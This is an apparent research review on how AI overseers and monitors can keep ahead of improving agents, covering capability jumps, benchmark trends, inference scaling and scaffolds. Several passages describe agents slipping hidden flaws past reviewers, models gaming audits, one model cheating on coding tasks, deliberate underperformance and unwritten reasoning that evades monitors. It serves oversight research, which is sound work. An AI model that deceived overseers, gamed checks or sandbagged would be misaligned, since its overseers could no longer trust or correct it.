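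The system also works only if harm is detected. In the experiment, the researchers knew which patches contained the flaws. If a real company noticed only half of them, the system could keep the observed rate at 5% while the true rate was 10%. Random errors in reporting harm average out over time, but an agent that has become more capable than its overseers is likely to cause consistent errors, which don't.

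### Whether the dangerous decisions are low-stakes

Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average. A target of 1% allows about 100 harmful outcomes in 10,000 decisions, which is too many if one of them could be fatal.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* makes the main objection to relying on low stakes at all. It accepts that people can usually fix a problem if they can see it and try again. But it concludes that humanity would probably survive in any world where this works for AI, so efforts to reduce the risk should focus on worlds where it doesn't. Yudkowsky's claim that people must succeed on the first critical try describes such a world. A critic replied that the paper's argument sets up a false dichotomy, because trial and error can also work partly, and research might make it work in cases where it would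 otherwise have failed.

Christiano assumes low stakes to separate one part of alignment, finding a good objective, from the problem of preventing catastrophic failures. He doesn't claim that the real world is low-stakes. Low-stakes alignment can't be harder than the full problem, so a researcher who gets stuck on it would probably have got stuck on the full problem too. He also thinks that failing to solve the low-stakes problem could end in disaster. Even if safeguards forced every large change to happen in small pieces over thousands of days, AI systems could make things steadily worse through changes that nobody understood.

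That answer justifies the research, but it gives a developer no reason to let an overseer fall behind an agent that can do irreversible harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that both of their claims about deployment do not hold in high-stakes settings. They suggest holding debates about candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, which would prevent some errors that retraining can only correct afterwards. They also suggest that an early, carefully contained system in a low-stakes setting could meanwhile do alignment research that helps make later systems safe.

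Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* relies on a similar assumption about whole models. It proposes auditing a model in many independent ways during training and monitoring it after release. If developers find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again. Anthropic did something like this with Claude 3.7. Tests of partly trained versions showed that the model was cheating on coding tasks, and Anthropic partly fixed the problem by changing the model's training.

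The plan assumes that some known technique would reveal a dangerously misaligned model before it did unrecoverable harm. Repeating the loop can weaken this assumption, because developers may keep a model that has only become good at passing the audits. Anthropic thinks thousands of rounds might be safe with enough varied and well-built checks, but that a handful of rounds could be too many with only two or three checks. It expects the approach to become unreliable for systems that are substantially superhuman at reasoning. It hopes that earlier systems will be able to do much of the safety research by then, but developers would first need to have caught any serious misalignment in those systems.

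## Whether capability gains come smoothly or in jumps

Hubinger's inspection timetable works only if an agent needs many training steps to learn to fool its overseer, and people who expect a sharp left turn doubt that it will. Both sides point to evidence about how evenly AI improves, but they often have different quantities in mind:

- Training loss is a model's average error in predicting its training data, usually the next token of a text.
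- A task score is the share of some set of problems that the model solves.
- The ability to mislead an overseer is how often the agent could get a bad piece of work approved.

One of these can change smoothly while another jumps. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a particular skill, and the model goes from giving the right token a 1% chance to giving it 99%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 99, or about 4.6, but the average over all tokens falls by less than 0.00005, too little to notice on a loss curve around 2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, describes the same pattern in real training runs, where loss curves show steady average improvement but individual abilities behave very differently.

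Task scores don't settle the question about overseers either, because an agent's ability to mislead its overseer depends on the overseer's skill as well as its own. Imagine a reviewer who catches every hidden flaw up to difficulty 50, and an agent whose best-hidden flaw starts at difficulty 40 and gets harder by 1 each week. The reviewer catches everything for ten weeks and then starts to miss the agent's best-hidden flaws, even though the agent improves at a constant rate throughout.

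### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The modern dispute about jumps began with comparisons of language models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from smaller models. One example is the ability to answer questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), this ability emerges at about 3 × 10²³ training operations, the scale of a model with 175 billion parameters.

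Around the same time, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, introduced "linearity" and "breakthroughness" as ways to describe such curves. These roughly separate tasks where performance rises steadily with scale from tasks where it rises sharply only at larger scales.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparent jumps in capability result from how models are scored. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens of the answer were wrong, the sudden improvement became gradual. They also made ordinary image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict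 enough metric.

The effect is easy to reproduce. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n tokens of an answer right with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per token | 5-token answer fully correct | 50-token answer fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.93 | 70% | 2.7% |
| 0.96 | 82% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 61% |

Each row adds 0.03 to the accuracy per token. The short answers improve steadily, while the long ones seem to go from mostly wrong to mostly right in the last step. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On a 100-question test, a model with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 60% chance of getting nothing right, in which case its ability would look like zero.

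Schaeffer and his co-authors showed that many reported cases of language models suddenly gaining an ability were weak evidence that this happens. They didn't claim that it can't happen. The comparison was also between separate models, often about ten times apart in size, so even a real jump between two sizes is little help in estimating how many training steps one model needs to gain the ability.

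This argument is encouraging for forecasting but less reassuring for an overseer. Suppose a coding agent can hide a flaw only if 50 details of its patch, tests and explanation all fit the cover story, and the reviewer notices every slip. An all-or-nothing metric is then the right one, because an almost perfect deception fails. As the agent's accuracy per detail rises from 0.90 to 0.99, its chance of success rises from 0.5% to 61%. If the reviewer notices only half of the slips, the chance rises from about 8% to 78%. A developer could have predicted these increases by measuring accuracy per detail, but counting only successful deceptions would have given little warning, because there would have been almost none until late.

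### A sudden change inside the model

Some transitions are more than an effect of scoring. Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found one by looking at the parts of a model that move information between positions in a text, called attention heads. If "Dr" came before "Harlow" earlier in a document, a model with induction heads can predict "Harlow" the next time it reads "Dr". It does this in two steps:

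1. One head marks each position with the token that came just before it.
2. A later head, the induction head, looks for an earlier position marked with the current token, then copies the token it finds there.

The researchers measured in-context learning by comparing the model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. A model that makes good use of what it has read should do much better on the later token. In models with at least two layers, this difference grew sharply early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a small bump there. One-layer models can't form induction heads, which work in two steps, and they showed no such change. When the researchers altered the design so that a single layer was enough, the change appeared in one-layer models too. The evidence that induction heads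 caused the change is strong for small models, but for larger ones it is mostly that the two occurred together.

A developer who inspects a model once a day could easily miss a window like this, because 2.5 billion tokens take about a quarter of an hour in a run that covers 15 trillion tokens in 60 days. The window could be much longer or shorter for larger models and different abilities, so a safe interval between inspections has to be based on measurements made during training.

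Much of the capability an agent gains during a run also comes from in-context learning, so this transition changed how much a model could learn from its input.

Researchers have since tried to find transitions in other models and to predict them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for them over raw training steps, because earlier work usually plotted results on a logarithmic scale, which compresses the later part of training. The reasoning is that a transition visible in raw steps is harder to dismiss as an artefact of plotting or scoring.

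The early warnings proposed so far rely on finer measurements. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* lists three: fitting a scaling law and looking for departures from it, tracking the probability a model gives to right answers before it starts producing them, and training simple probes to detect whether the model already represents the relevant information. The second applies the metric argument during training and would have shown steady progress in every row of the table above.

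All three work best when a developer already knows which ability to look for. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) repeats an older observation that large models are highly predictable in general, yet nobody can tell in advance which abilities will appear or when. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a change in a model's internals and the matching change in its behaviour need not happen together or be equally abrupt. An overseer with the right tools gets a warning if the internal change comes first, but if the behaviour changes first, the tools only help explain it afterwards.

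### What the broad trends look like

The steadiest evidence comes from combining many tests. For its Epoch Capabilities Index, the research organisation Epoch AI gives each model one score based on at least four results from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that republishes the index, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the distance between models has meaning. Earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index.

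According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 167, about 2 points above a line drawn at that rate from GPT-5's score.

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The change came roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which they train to think at length before answering. The frontier score on the index rose from 130 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. That is a gain of 12.7 points in six months, compared with about 4 at the earlier rate. Even this gain came in stages, with o1-mini scoring 136.6 in between.

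For an overseer, a change in the agents' rate of improvement matters nearly as much as a jump. Suppose an overseer starts 3 index points ahead and the agent gains nothing within a run. If new agents improve by 8 points a year, the lead lasts four and a half months. At 15 points a year, it lasts less than two and a half. Updating the overseer every four months would therefore have been safe before 2024 but unsafe afterward, even though no single model would have looked alarming.

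METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizons, mostly on software tasks. In January 2026, it moved to a larger set of tasks and recalculated how quickly the 50% horizon doubles (METR, 2026).

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

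The choice of starting date changes the doubling time by more than a factor of two. The choice of tasks matters as well. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes although the model was the same, so anyone who set an old figure beside a new one would have seen a jump that never happened. (METR used the old estimates for models from before 2023 in both versions of the longest series.)

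All of these figures predate 3 March 2026, when METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its statistical model that had made its curves too shallow. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is about a month of progress at the 89-day rate. Older models' horizons changed less, so the January figures probably make recent growth look slightly too fast.

Other uncertainties are larger. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes in January, about six months of growth at the 89-day rate. Comparisons between models are more certain than this range suggests because the models attempt mostly the same tasks, but the trend still can't rule out jumps of a few months' progress. One of the main researchers on the original work warned in METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

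### Where models have left the trend

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported a clearer departure from trend in cyber-attack skills. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, measures the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time with a fixed allowance of tokens. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

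Even before the two new models arrived, the revision would have made a schedule based on the November figure too slow. At the February rate, the horizon would more than triple in the 8 months it had been expected to take to double.

AISI doesn't know whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Both completed nearly all of its longest tasks, so AISI can't tell how far above the earlier trend they are. That trend seems fairly solid, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. In software tasks, Mythos Preview barely changed the trend. Adding it to METR's 80% series shortened the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4. This may be partly because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

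Scores rose more sharply on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, both well above a straight-line projection from the first results. (Astra's figure is for the foundation's standard scaffold, and another scaffold gave a much higher one the same day.) Over roughly the same six months, the best score on the Epoch index rose from 158.6 to 167, only slightly faster than usual.

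Part of the rise may be an artifact of the metric, because a score near zero can hide a lot of partial progress. But a developer who used the benchmark to decide when an agent needed closer supervision would still have had almost no warning from the March score, and by July it would have been too late for an early warning.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

A model's average score can rise smoothly even when it gains each ability suddenly. For example, a model might learn 100 tasks over two years, going from complete failure to perfect performance on each one within a single week. If those weeks are spread evenly, its average score across the tasks rises by about 1 point a week.

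GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and gets mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate therefore describes the group of tasks much better than it describes most of the individual tasks.

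Success rates on some tasks jumped between two releases. Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded at a METR task that involved training a small chat model with reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, succeeded every time. On a task about finding the formula behind some data, the success rate went from 0% to 83%. On a third task, both models failed every time. These were among the few public tasks that Opus 4.5 didn't already solve every time. METR usually makes only about eight attempts at each task, so the percentages are rough. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks.

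Results for one of Anthropic's later models are just as uneven. The table combines scores from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* with a coding score from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo (simulated robot arms) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 37.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 13.6 |
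| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.6% | 74.2% | 8.6 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (using a computer) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 5.8 |
| AA-Briefcase (office work) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 4.6 |

Scores already near 100% have less room to rise, which explains some of the difference, but not why robot control improved eight times as much as office work. Anthropic, which reported these figures itself, says the model got better at controlling robots even on tasks it had never explicitly trained on, so a general gain may have improved its performance in an area its developers hadn't targeted.

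If twenty of the 100 imaginary tasks depended on one missing ability, the average would jump by 20 points in the week the model acquired it. The Epoch index hasn't jumped like that since 2024, so dozens of benchmarks probably haven't been held back by the same missing ability. But the ability to mislead a particular overseer could be just one task among the hundred, and the average would barely change when the model acquired it.

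### Testing only the releases

Infrequent testing can also make smooth gains look like jumps. If an agent improves at a constant 14 index points a year, a developer who tests every month sees gains of a little over 1 point, while one who tests every six months sees gains of 7. If the overseer starts each interval 3 points ahead, the agent will have passed it by the second developer's next test.

Real releases come at irregular intervals and bring gains of irregular size. The following scores for Anthropic's Opus models come from Epoch AI.

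| Model | Release | Score | Gain | Gain expected at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

An overseer with a 3-point lead at each release would have kept it through two of these four intervals and lost it in the other two. To a developer planning for the average gain of 2.9 points, that lead would have seemed just enough. Each score is uncertain by 2 or 3 points, so some of the unevenness may be noise, but a developer choosing an interval faces the same noise and needs a margin for it.

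The size of the gains varies across other companies' releases too. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI measured this gain itself, and it was modest compared with the gain in Fable 5.2's robot score.

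Capability can also increase between releases. After reporting on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in the model's development). The newer version completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that a notable jump doesn't always require a new model release. An outside tester who examined only the first version would have had an outdated result, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

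Release data are nearly useless for assessing Hubinger's timetable. Two releases ten weeks apart can show that an ability appeared during those ten weeks, but not whether it took 500 training steps or 500,000 to develop. Developers could find out by testing the checkpoints they save during training, but outsiders can do so only if developers share them.

### What this gives each side

Christiano expects each AI to be preceded by a slightly weaker version, and this fits the broad record well. The largest recent burst on the Epoch index took several months and several models, and each of those models could have helped oversee the next. The metric argument also supports the view that an amplified overseer stays ahead, because it suggests that many apparent surprises would have been visible to anyone measuring partial progress.

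Soares and Yudkowsky can reply that their prediction concerns systems more capable than today's, so a straight trend line so far is compatible with it. That is fair, but it means the trends give their view little support. Their stronger evidence is the individual abilities that have improved much faster than the average, and sometimes faster than specialists expected.

One of those abilities matters for oversight because an overseer can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task that GPT-6 Astra can complete with a 50% success rate without written reasoning, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers' earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra came close to the limit of their tests, so the true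 figure could be from 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes would be more than a year ahead of the forecast.

The ability to think silently removes a check that some overseers depend on, although it isn't the same as an ability to mislead, since the model may have nothing to hide. This happened while the Epoch index was rising at close to its normal pace.

A developer can test for the more dangerous ability directly by asking each checkpoint to slip a known flaw past the current overseer and recording how close it comes. The score could count how many details gave the flaw away, which would show progress before the first success. This should produce a usable curve for weak models. But a model that had learned to hide its abilities could fail on purpose, and the curve would then look smooth even if the model's ability had jumped.

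## How much an agent can gain without retraining

Testing every checkpoint shows a developer what training has added to an agent, but not how much more the same checkpoint could do with better information, a longer run or different software around it (the within-run gain).

An agent can gain ability in three ways while its weights stay fixed:

- **It can learn from its input.** A model computes each new token from the text before it, so examples, corrections or a page of documentation can change its answers.
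- **It can compute for longer.** A model does a limited amount of computation per token, so writing out intermediate steps lets it carry out a longer calculation. It can also check its work or start again.
- **It can use a scaffold.** When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model can then execute programs, search files or reread its notes.

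These usually work together. A longer run brings more feedback to learn from, and the scaffold determines how much of it the agent keeps.

### Learning from examples

What a model learns during a test is hard to separate from what it already knew. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by changing the rules of arithmetic. In one version the plus sign might mean multiplication, and in another every result might be 5 too high. The models had to infer the rule from solved examples.

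| Model | No examples | 8 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9% | 61.4% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 40.8% | 46.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 16.9% |

The scores start near 20% because ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about a fifth of the questions. GPT-5 gained 53.5 points from the first eight examples and only 13.9 from the next 504, while the smallest model in the table learned almost nothing. When GPT-5 was given the rule in words and no examples, it scored 83.7%, about the same as with 64 examples. An agent that finds the right page of a manual might therefore gain as much as it would from dozens of examples.

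The effect of adding examples to the input varies across models and tasks. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro generally improved by about the same amount each time the number of examples doubled. In *AdapShot* (2026), however, the small model Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that three examples in the input helped as much as fine-tuning on 5,000. Fine-tuning on more data kept improving the models, while adding more examples to the input eventually made them worse.

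### Learning from feedback

An agent at work usually tries something, sees what went wrong and tries again; it rarely receives hundreds of solved examples. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of learning by pairing a model with a teacher that commented on its wrong answers without revealing the right ones. GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models improved over several rounds, but they still failed many problems that the teacher's comments should have helped them solve.

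The researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to make better use of such comments. With feedback, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard mathematics problems, and the skill carried over to coding and puzzles. Training can therefore increase how much an agent gains during a run, so a developer has to measure that gain again after each update.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed team, measures learning over much longer runs. Its 134 tasks, which include scientific analysis, software engineering and formal proofs, take human experts an average of 57 hours. An agent can run its own tests without limit and submit work to a separate judge, which scores the work against hidden criteria and returns feedback. Claude Opus 4.8's average best score rose from 39.0 after two hours to 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve.

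A longer run allows more attempts, so an agent's best score can rise through luck alone. To check for this, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. It reached 43.0 in one continuous run. When the time was split into six separate two-hour attempts, with everything erased in between, its best results averaged 36.1. Opus 4.8 therefore gained 6.9 points from building on its earlier work.

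Averaged over many tasks, the scores closely follow the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where t is the time worked, S_max is the highest score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets how steeply the score rises. For Opus 4.8, a rough fit to the published scores gives a ceiling of 55, half of it reached after about 50 minutes, and a β of 1. These values reproduce all six of its reported scores to within about 0.3 points.

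A curve like this would help a developer choose how large a lead the overseer needs. The researchers accurately predicted the second half of the twelve-hour curves from the first six and a half hours. Progress on a single task is much less predictable. When GPT-5.5 worked on reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came after four hours, when it concentrated on one component of the problem.

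Newer models also learn faster during a run. On 18 tasks where all the models started with similar scores, GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026) gained about eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). *EdgeBench* estimates that this gain doubles about every three months. In the example at the start, the agent gained 0.5 units during a run and the overseer's lead was 3. At that rate, the agent's gain would reach 4 after nine months, and no update interval would be short enough unless the lead had grown too. Benchmark points don't translate directly into an ability to fool an overseer, but a fixed allowance for within-run gain would probably go out of date quickly.

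An agent that keeps what it learned from earlier attempts can also do better when it retries the same tasks. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 of 97 tasks on its first trial and 48 by its fourth.

### More computation on the same task

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent can use, to keep tests affordable and comparable. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported the effects of raising the limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks remained unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost only about $10 on average.

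In an illustrative example from AISI, an agent succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times from the smaller to the larger, so each doubling adds an average of a little over 5 percentage points. A developer who tested only at 2 million tokens could conclude that the agent rarely succeeds, while a user who spent a few more dollars would see it succeed 30% of the time.

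AISI's later *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models' time horizon on short cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, rises from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Tasks that take people longer also tend to need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished "The Last Ones", a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

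The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If a horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would double in less than three months on a trend 60% steeper. A developer who tests only at a low budget could underestimate both how much an agent gains within a run and how fast new models are improving.

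Extra computation helps more in some cases than in others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models a much larger computation budget than usual on five benchmarks. They also let the models submit repeated answers, and summarised earlier work when the input grew too long.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain in points |
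|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on them by about 25%, according to AISI. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

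McFadyen and colleagues also divided each budget among ten attempts instead of using it all on one. On HealthBench, where a question counted as solved if any attempt did well enough, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, probably because each attempt needs a lot of computation to make progress.

Those extra successes are useful only if someone can pick out the good attempt. When the researchers counted a model's first or last answer instead of its best one, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench because models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they weren't. An agent in deployment gets feedback this reliable only from something like a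 test suite or proof checker.

### Comparing these gains with further training

Adding a calculator and adding more training data are hard to compare, because they improve different scores. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If an improvement lets a model trained with C operations perform as well as an unimproved model trained with C′ operations, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the developer would have needed five times as much training compute to get the same result without the improvement.

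"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) measures the gain from a technique as how many times more training compute would be needed to improve performance by the same amount. It calculates these gains from published results, not new experiments. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, given a few solved examples, beat the 175-billion-parameter version without examples on a set of language tasks. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one had used about 26 times as much compute, and the gain from the examples was more than 26. On two other benchmarks, the same technique gave a gain of only about 2.

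"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" expresses the gain from each improvement as the increase in training compute that would raise performance by the same amount. Most of the improvements it reviews were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times. Several required light fine-tuning, usually costing less than 1% of the original training, so they don't count as gains within a run. Among those that left the weights unchanged, asking a model to reason step by step was equivalent to about 9 times the training compute on several benchmarks. An agent scaffold that explored and tested many possible programs was equivalent to more than 10 times on a coding benchmark, but it used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

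These numbers are rough and describe the models of that time. Davidson and colleagues didn't have high confidence in any single estimate, and they found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in newer models. Matching a model with 20 times the training on one benchmark also doesn't mean matching it at everything. They suggested that developers use a "safety buffer", introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous, because cheap additions might raise it to that level.

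### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A scaffold can have a large effect on a model's score, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that scores an agent on how many moves it needs compared with people, and scores on it rose steeply during 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the model with two scaffolds and six levels of reasoning effort.

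| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra has to choose which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to keep Astra's earlier reasoning about a game between moves, and compacts the record when it gets too long, so Astra can build on that reasoning instead of reconstructing it from notes.

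OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

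Astra's headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different effort levels. With effort held equal, the Provider Adapter adds 36 points at max effort and 45 at high. Because each scaffold combines several features, the comparison doesn't show how much retained reasoning contributes by itself.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can overstate progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because the games have fixed rules and clear goals that much real work lacks.

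The result doesn't mean that scaffolds in general add this much. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a scaffold containing game-specific strategies, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's own reasoning, so it should be useful on more tasks, but it can't help much where the agent already has a good record of its earlier work.

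ARC Prize publishes the two sets of results separately because they suit different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The score from the scaffold the agent will use is more relevant to an overseer. OpenAI says ChatGPT and Codex already use retained reasoning and compaction.

### What one test can establish

A test with one budget and one scaffold gives a lower bound on what the same weights can do with a larger budget or a different scaffold. Extra examples or longer reasoning can reduce a score, but whoever runs the agent can then go back to the tested settings, so the best available result should be at least as good as the tested one. However, luck can inflate a score, and so can an evaluator who tells the agent which answers are right, so the bound applies only to what the test measured.

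A lower bound on an agent's capability can be far too low to be useful. Suppose a reviewer can reliably judge cyber work that takes an expert up to 6 hours, and the agent's horizon in a test with 2.5 million tokens is 2 hours, well within the reviewer's limit. If a customer allows 50 million tokens and the horizon rises to 14 hours, as in AISI's estimate for the best models, the agent can produce work far beyond what the reviewer can judge.

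Testing at several budgets makes this less likely. If success is still rising at the highest budget, the agent can probably do more. A flat curve is more reassuring, but only for that scaffold, because an agent that keeps losing its earlier reasoning may stop improving well before its limit. Capping tokens doesn't necessarily contain the gain either, since Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter in games it solved with both scaffolds.

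### Giving the overseer the same budget and tools

The overseer can also think for longer and use better tools. If the agent gains 4 units during a run and the overseer gains 4 while reviewing it, the overseer's lead is unchanged. This works best when the overseer comes from a model at least as capable as the agent and can test the agent's work by running code or checking a proof.

A weaker overseer may need a larger token budget than the agent. AISI describes one recent model whose cyber horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. An overseer built from that model and given 50 million tokens would have a longer horizon than a frontier agent given 2.5 million, 4 hours against 2. If both had 50 million, the agent's horizon would be 14 hours and the overseer's would still be 4. These figures show why equal budgets don't guarantee equal gains,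 although they measure how well models carry out attacks, and judging an attack may be easier.

Better information can also give the overseer an advantage over the agent. In the experiments by Klissarov and colleagues, the teacher could be the same base model as the student and still give useful feedback, because it could see the correct solution or the results of hidden tests. Reviewers of real work seldom have a correct solution, and the agent often knows more than they do about how it reached its result.

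Extra time doesn't automatically close that gap. In the *EdgeBench* comparison, Opus 4.8 did better with twelve continuous hours than with six fresh starts totaling twelve hours. A reviewer that starts each session without a record of earlier ones would probably have the same disadvantage. Giving it the agent's full history should help because it could then learn from whatever the agent learned from, which is the idea behind Christiano's question to Alfour.

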